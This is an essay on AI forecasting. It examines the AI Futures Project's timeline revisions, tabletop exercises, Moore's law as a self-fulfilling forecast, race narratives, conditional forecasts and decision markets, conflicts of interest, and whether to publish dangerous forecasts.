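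METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of developers, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. Raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4, with everything else in the first row unchanged, brings the date forward by 20 months.

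Epoch AI tried a different measurement, using the public code of OpenAI's Codex tool. AI judges estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the main contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The increase is consistent with growing uplift, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

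The doubling time is uncertain too. According to Lifland and colleagues, the figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of improvement. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that growth was slower.

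Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate the gain by the same factor each time, the estimated doubling time will still be right, but the estimate of present uplift will be too high. The two surveys also may not be comparable, because the 1.25 was a median among the heaviest users of Claude Code and the 4 was a geometric mean for a different model.

The full model gives an earlier date than this simple formula. A reader quoted its uplift-based median with Kokotajlo's settings as October 2027, seven months earlier. The full model accounts for AI speeding up AI research, and its doubling time can shrink as AI takes over more of the coding.

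### Objections to the new measures

Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that speeding up programmers is different from replacing them, because someone may still have to plan each component and set up the work before AI can do it. A reply defended uplift as a measure, arguing that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup shows how close it is to doing everything.

The reply is sound if AI improves at all parts of the job together. But suppose AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed. The uplift would be 20, and the company would still need programmers. If the remaining 5% proved especially hard to automate, uplift could stay near 20 for years. A planner should therefore look for a second sign, such as how much working software companies produce without any programmer involved.

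The AI Futures Project's use of revenue in its forecast drew more criticism. The team assumes that a leading AI company's annualised revenue rises exponentially with the capability of its models, as measured by Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The team also guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Readers objected that revenue can rise without the models getting better, because customers can adopt existing AI more widely or suppliers can finance their purchases. Competition could also hold revenue down while capability rises. The team acknowledges that revenue depends on more than capability, and it assumed that revenue growth would slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

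Kokotajlo became slightly more confident when forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because all three use the same underlying model of how compute grows and how AI speeds up research. A mistake in that model would shift all three dates together. The team also says it may have unconsciously picked numbers that fit its existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling on his inputs.

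### Measuring progress against *AI 2027*

The team also compares actual AI progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August the team estimated that AI had progressed 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. In the scenario, an Automated Coder arrives at about the start of 2027, 1.75 years after the scenario was published. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive 2.33 years after publication (1.75 ÷ 0.75), in mid-2027. At 90% it would arrive in March 2027, and at 70% in October. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this comparison.

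The political predictions did worse. In the scenario, China has brought its AI companies together into one national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. OpenBrain also has better security than the team thinks Anthropic or OpenAI had in August.

The largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI. The survey the team had chosen to track showed no increase, but team members felt that people were talking about AI far more than a year earlier. A critic replied that they were mostly hearing from people who were already interested. One member agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey over the team's impressions. The same member suggested that attention perhaps should never have counted towards the speed of AI progress, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

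That is a good argument, but leaving out the survey would also have made the forecast dates earlier. Forecasters who drop a measure after it contradicts their forecast should show the result with and without it. Better still, they could decide at the start which predictions are about capability and which are about politics.

### What Plan A changed

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, about what governments should do. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public and let companies in several countries advance slowly together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, instead of in 2030 without the agreement. The team recommends Plan A but does not present it as its best guess about the future. It does intend the effects of the policy as predictions.

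The team calls its method scenario scrutiny. Someone proposing a policy tries to write a detailed, believable story in which it works, and often discovers a missing step or an unpleasant side effect. Writing the story also raises questions that a forecaster can't answer with an arrival date. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a system for monitoring data centres that would let the United States audit at least 98.5% of China's chips. A government considering the deal would want to know what a secret project could do with the other 1.5%. If only compute mattered, the hidden chips would need more than five years to do what all of China's chips could do in a month. But a secret project might also find more efficient software, so the forecaster has to model software and compute separately.

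Research for Plan A led to one documented change in the forecasting model. In the earlier version, software improvements made the leading AI more capable immediately, although a company has to train a new model before it benefits from most of them. The August version simulates these training runs.

For illustration, suppose AI improves itself in five steps that need 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 months of research, or 7.75 months in total. If each step also needs a month of training, the total rises to 12.75 months, and the last step takes five weeks instead of about one. Adding training time to the model therefore makes a very sudden jump from the Automated Coder to superintelligence less likely. It also lets the model estimate what would happen if a government restricted the compute available for AI development, which someone planning a slowdown needs to know.

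The August update also clarified that the forecast dates are now based on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for obstacles such as government intervention, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none.

Government officials deciding whether to intervene will underestimate the risk of doing nothing if they take it from a forecast that already allows for intervention.

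Plan A may have prompted the clarification, which came a month later. Its 2030 and 2040 dates for superintelligence differ because governments act, so anyone writing it would have had to ask which kind of date the model produced. However, the team says only that it discussed the issue and found the new definition more informative. It gives Plan A as the reason for simulating training runs, but not as a reason for the clarification.

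| Revision | Effect | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt model, December 2025 | Coding automation 3–5 years later | Mostly mistakes and omissions in the old model |
| Default settings on the website, January 2026 | None on the forecasts | Confusion among readers |
| Faster time-horizon growth, April 2026 | Automated Coder about 1.5 years earlier | New data |
| Uplift and revenue added, August 2026 | Small change in dates | Weakness of time horizons, and new data |
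| Training runs simulated, August 2026 | Slower progress after the Automated Coder | Research for Plan A |
| Dates assume no deliberate slowdown, August 2026 | Clearer meaning | Discussion within the team, possibly helped by Plan A |

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles had made substantial errors about their new dates. The team made the January change to reduce this confusion, switching the website's default results from those based on Lifland's estimates to those based on Kokotajlo's.

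### What planning games can teach forecasters

The team also learns from tabletop exercises, in which people play the roles of governments, companies and AI systems in an imagined crisis. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen of these exercises, which involved hundreds of people. The team has run over 30 in total, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Each takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Past players include AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists.

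The game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team chose this point because it trusts its predictions much less after that, when governments might consider extreme measures. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

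The team says the games have helped its thinking about how AGI might develop, but it doesn't seem to have published a forecast that it changed because of one. The results also depend on the starting position. Every game begins just after a successful theft, so it makes sense that the players go on to attack each other's computers. A forecaster can't use the games to estimate how likely the theft was.

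Researchers have published more about another game, Intelligence Rising, in which players act as states and AI developers racing to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version after 30 events. The game's aims included finding critical decisions and gaps in research, as well as teaching the players. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Gruetzemacher also designed the 2019 forecasting cycle, which included role-playing games to improve scenarios.

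Several patterns recurred in those games. Races between developers were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity strongly influenced who stayed ahead, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the direction of AI development.

Forecasters can use these patterns to write better questions. A forecaster who watches several agreements collapse might ask not only whether the United States and China will sign one, but also how likely it is to last two years. If the players keep leaving because they can't check what the others are doing, the forecaster could ask for that probability with and without inspections. Both questions would be useful to a government considering something like Plan A.

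The games are much weaker evidence for the answers. Facilitators can give memorable games too much weight, and players with four hours and nothing to lose may take risks that real officials wouldn't. The rules also reflect the designers' beliefs about how AI develops. If a war broke out in 10 of 43 games, the rate would be 23%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Playing more games would shrink this margin, but it wouldn't correct the bias if the rules made war too easy.

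Organisers could measure what people learn from their games with little effort. They could ask players and forecasters for a few probabilities before and after each game, and list the questions that came up during play that they couldn't answer with the forecasting model. They could also run the same game with a different starting position or slower AI progress. If agreements collapsed in every version, forecasters would have more reason to take the result seriously.

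## When a forecast changes what it predicts

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in the hope that governments would adopt it. If they did, the project's own forecasts of superintelligence around 2030 would turn out wrong. Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast on the events it predicts. A forecast of fast progress can help bring that progress about by drawing money and talented people into AI, while a forecast of danger can prompt safeguards that prevent it. A prediction that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous can do both, since it may interest investors as well as regulators.

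### How Moore's law became a plan

The best-documented case comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, from about 60 components to about 64,000, mainly to argue that chips would make electronics cheap. The trend held well, and in 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

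Gordon Moore said in a 1997 Scientific American interview (*Gordon E. Moore*) that Moore's law had in one respect become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they "put the effort in to make it happen". Intel alone expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year.

A shared schedule was useful to Intel, which needed other companies to have the materials and manufacturing equipment for each new generation of chips ready at the right time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a historical study, describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law heavily for this reason. They also set up national and then international roadmaps for what the industry should develop and how fast. The roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

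People in the chip industry clearly used Moore's law as a target, but it is hard to tell how much of the progress the forecast caused. Moore later said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). However, the first ten years of doubling came long before the industry's 1994 roadmap, and companies had a good reason to keep making chips denser anyway, because it made each component cheaper. No chip industry developed without Moore's law, so there is nothing to compare the real one with.

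### AI investment

The nearest equivalent in AI is the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and many developers and investors use this relationship to make major investment decisions. Their money then pays for the larger models that continue the trend.

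That is good evidence for one step of the process, but scaling laws predict technical scores, not sales. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the laws implied. Companies also invest because customers are already paying, as Anthropic's orders for computing capacity showed, so we can't tell from the growth in spending how much of it the forecasts caused.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay forecasting the future of AI became the basis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund, according to Goldman (2025) in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. Weijin Research, in *When AI Hype Outran the Money*, puts the fund at over $20 billion by June 2026, before its fortunes reversed. The forecast moved a lot of money, but buying shares from other investors doesn't directly pay for a data centre.

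A scenario can also scare investors. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a story set in 2028 in which AI agents have replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapses. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points the next day. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, names the story as the main reason, although Citrini had stated that it wasn't a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests only that the story may have been partly responsible. Investors were already nervous. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a rebuttal that the trading firm Citadel Securities published within days. The episode is decent evidence that a scenario can move share prices, but not that it can slow AI down.

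Even a forecast that greatly changes spending may not change the arrival date much. Suppose effective compute grows fourfold a year, and investors respond to a forecast by doubling their spending once, after which growth continues at the old rate. If twice the money buys twice the compute, every later milestone arrives six months earlier, because compute was already doubling every six months. The forecast would have to raise the growth rate to bring AI forward by years.

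### Talk of a race between states

Many American politicians and executives believe that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. If China's leaders come to believe this too, they may start to race, even if they weren't racing before.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is far from clear that a race to superintelligence exists. There is less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and China, at least in public, doesn't obviously behave as if it is trying to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in the paper, concludes that the race narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China.

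The effect on American politics is easier to see. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and finds that both parties want to avoid any regulation that would hold the country back. Some people also cite forecasts of early superintelligence as a reason to race. In 2024 Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States compete fiercely, partly so that it could later use some of its lead time for safety work.

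There is much less evidence that this talk has changed what China does. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so scholars have to infer their motives from public statements and successive drafts of rules. Stronger evidence would be Chinese planning documents that cite American statements about a race as a reason to spend more. A self-fulfilling race is a serious possibility, but nobody has yet shown that one is happening.

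### When a predicted harm doesn't happen

Forecasts of danger create a different problem for anyone trying to learn from them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a power grid within two years. The government pays for new defences, and two years later the grid is still running. Critics call the forecast a false alarm, and officials claim that the defences worked.

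Suppose the true chance of an attack without the defences was either 40%, as forecast, or 20%, and the defences either halved the risk or did nothing. The table gives the chance of no attack in each case.

| | Defences halve the risk | Defences do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast was right (40%) | 80% | 60% |
| Forecast was too high (20%) | 90% | 80% |

If officials thought all four cases equally likely beforehand, two quiet years should barely change their views. Their confidence in the forecast should fall from 50% to about 45%, and their confidence in the defences should rise from 50% to about 55%. More cases of the same kind wouldn't fully solve the problem. A correct forecast with useful defences and an exaggerated forecast with useless ones both give an 80% chance of no attack, so officials couldn't tell the two apart even with data from a hundred similar countries, if all of them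 had acted.

The forecaster may also have already allowed for the government's response. In 2020 Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that his estimate assumes humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risk, and that the risk would probably be far higher without any such effort. In the power grid case, a forecaster who expects a 40% risk without defences and 20% with them, and thinks the government has an even chance of acting, would publish 30%. An official who took that as the risk if the government does nothing would underestimate it by 10 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's dates avoid this problem because they assume no slowdown.

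### Asking for a forecast with and without the action

Conditional forecasts offer a partial remedy. Before deciding, the government asks for the chance of an attack if it builds the defences and the chance if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 20% and 40% is saying that the defences should halve the chance of an attack, and nobody can later confuse one number with the other. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask such questions about investment and diplomacy too.

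The first weakness is that only one of the two forecasts is ever scored. If the government builds the defences, the 40% forecast is never tested. This can give forecasters a reason to lie. Suppose a forecaster believes that a good measure would leave a 30% chance of harm and a useless one would leave 90%. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.21 if the government picks the good measure, but only 0.09 if it picks the useless one, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. By claiming that the good measure would leave a 95% chance of harm, the forecaster can get the government to pick the useless measure and so expect a better score. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) discusses the general problem, which can arise whenever the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

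Decision-makers can fix this by sometimes choosing at random and adjusting scores for how likely each choice was. However, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, they then sometimes have to take an action they expect to be worse. A company choosing between two product lines might accept this, but a government deciding whether to defend its power grid probably won't.

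The second weakness is that a decision to act may itself be bad news, as in the testing-laboratory example. Suppose the government thinks it equally likely that criminals are or are not planning an attack, and will soon learn which is true from secret intelligence.

| Intelligence | Chance of attack without defences | Chance of attack with defences | Chance the government builds defences |
|---|---|---|---|
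| Criminals are planning an attack | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| They aren't | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The defences halve the risk in both cases, from 40% to 20% on average. But if the government builds them, there is a 90% chance that the intelligence was bad, so the chance of an attack is 32% (0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 5%). If it doesn't build them, the chance is 16% (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10%). A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore answer 32% and 16%, and a careless official would conclude that the defences double the risk.

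The blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes a real market that gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and implied a chance of about 5% if it didn't. Traders probably thought a no-fly zone would lead to war. But the probabilities could have been the same if traders thought declaring one would only reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had assumed.

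The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed using such markets to make decisions, thinks good design can avoid the problem. His *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an experiment with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always landed tails. People traded contracts that paid out on heads, knowing that the organiser would reveal which kind of coin B was a day before trading closed. The organiser would then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel trades on the other. Coin A was slightly more likely to land heads, but early traders priced B far above it because they would get their money back if B turned out to be the tails coin and wasn't flipped.

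Hanson answers that the bias appears only when new information arrives between the forecast and the decision. A government can announce when it will decide, collect forecasts just before then, and let people with the officials' information take part. This is a good answer for many decisions, but it is harder to apply to AI security, where the most important evidence may be classified or belong to a company. Officials could recruit forecasters with security clearances, but that would make the forecasts harder for outsiders to check.

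### Trials of conditional questions

Researchers have asked conditional questions about AI policy at least twice. The first study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), gives the median answers of 46 biology and biosecurity experts on the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

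| Condition | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their models against misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders | 0.4% |

The experts thought these two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. An official can use this answer because it includes measures a government could adopt and roughly how much they would help.

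The second study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), was broader but less specific. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, both under business as usual and with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% with these efforts. But the survey didn't define the efforts in any detail, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. A ministry can therefore use the results as evidence that experts think action would help, but not to decide which action to fund.

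Nobody can score both sides of these forecasts, but a randomised trial avoids this problem because some participants receive the treatment and others don't. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. One group had internet access alone, and the other also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

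| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Even the superforecasters, whose forecast for the internet-only group was close, were wrong about the effect of AI. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what today's models can do. It is more useful as a warning about conditional forecasts, because a planner needs the difference between the forecasts with and without AI, and that difference can be wrong even when one of the forecasts is close.

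Governments could run similar tests of some policies. If a retraining scheme has too few places, officials can allocate them by lottery, ask forecasters beforehand how many people with and without a place will find work, and score both forecasts. They can't do this with a treaty or a national ban.

### Forecasters with something to gain

People who build, invest in or campaign about AI produce many of the best-known forecasts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifts in AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure. That may be true of some executives, but it can't explain every early date. In 2011, long before the current investment boom, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Company leaders' recent forecasts have also missed by less than most independent ones. A forecaster's conflict of interest is therefore a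 good reason to check the forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

An investor who makes a forecast at least loses money if it is badly wrong, but can also profit from a false forecast by persuading others to buy and selling to them before the predicted date. Campaigners face a similar temptation because frightening forecasts can help them raise money and pass laws. In the debate about China, much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

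Rewards for accuracy may be too small to stop forecasters from misreporting their beliefs to influence a decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who care about the decision as well as their score. Suppose a ministry pays a forecaster $1,000 minus $1,000 times the squared error. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% but reports 60% loses only $90 on average (0.3² × $1,000). The forecaster may accept that loss if the higher number helps to win a contract or pass a law they want.

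Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independent researchers would try to reproduce influential models, test their assumptions and compare their predictions with outcomes. The tests that forecasts rely on should be independent too. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems weren't told this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

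Forecasters have difficulty being fully independent because AI companies have the best data on their own progress, and many forecasters know each other and work with the same evidence. Even the RAND review is connected to the companies it discusses, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft under human direction. A practical minimum would be for forecasters to disclose their employers, investments and major donors, and for at least one team without such ties to see the underlying data.

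### Whether to publish a dangerous forecast

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A capability forecast could create one if it shows a criminal which step they can't do themselves that AI will soon be able to do for them, or convinces a government that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Gruetzemacher suggested in 2019 that institutions might keep their most detailed scenarios private for this kind of reason.

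Moore's law shows that a published forecast can help competitors. Moore thought the law was the best thing he ever did for the Japanese chip industry. Japanese companies had struggled to plan while the technology seemed to move in random directions, but once they could see where it was heading, they became formidable competitors. Someone worried about an AI race could make the same argument against publishing a detailed path to superintelligence.

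The first reason to publish a forecast is that outsiders can then look for mistakes in it. The AI Futures Project's readers, for example, have raised several serious objections to its models. Secrecy also favours people who already have inside knowledge, including investors who can trade on it, while small governments and charities have to plan without it. If forecasters withhold only their most alarming results, the published forecasts will make AI look further away and safer than the forecasters believe it is. Rivals who suspect that a forecast is being kept secret may also assume the worst.

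Forecasters can often separate the useful part of a forecast from the dangerous part. A ministry deciding when to start screening DNA orders needs the probabilities and the date, but not a list of the steps that weapon-makers still find difficult. The forecaster could publish the probabilities and the date, and give the list only to officials and companies that can build defences. If a forecast is too dangerous to publish at all, the forecaster could leave a dated copy with a trusted institution so that somebody can score it later. Withholding should be the exception, though, because planners can't prepare for a danger that nobody has mentioned.
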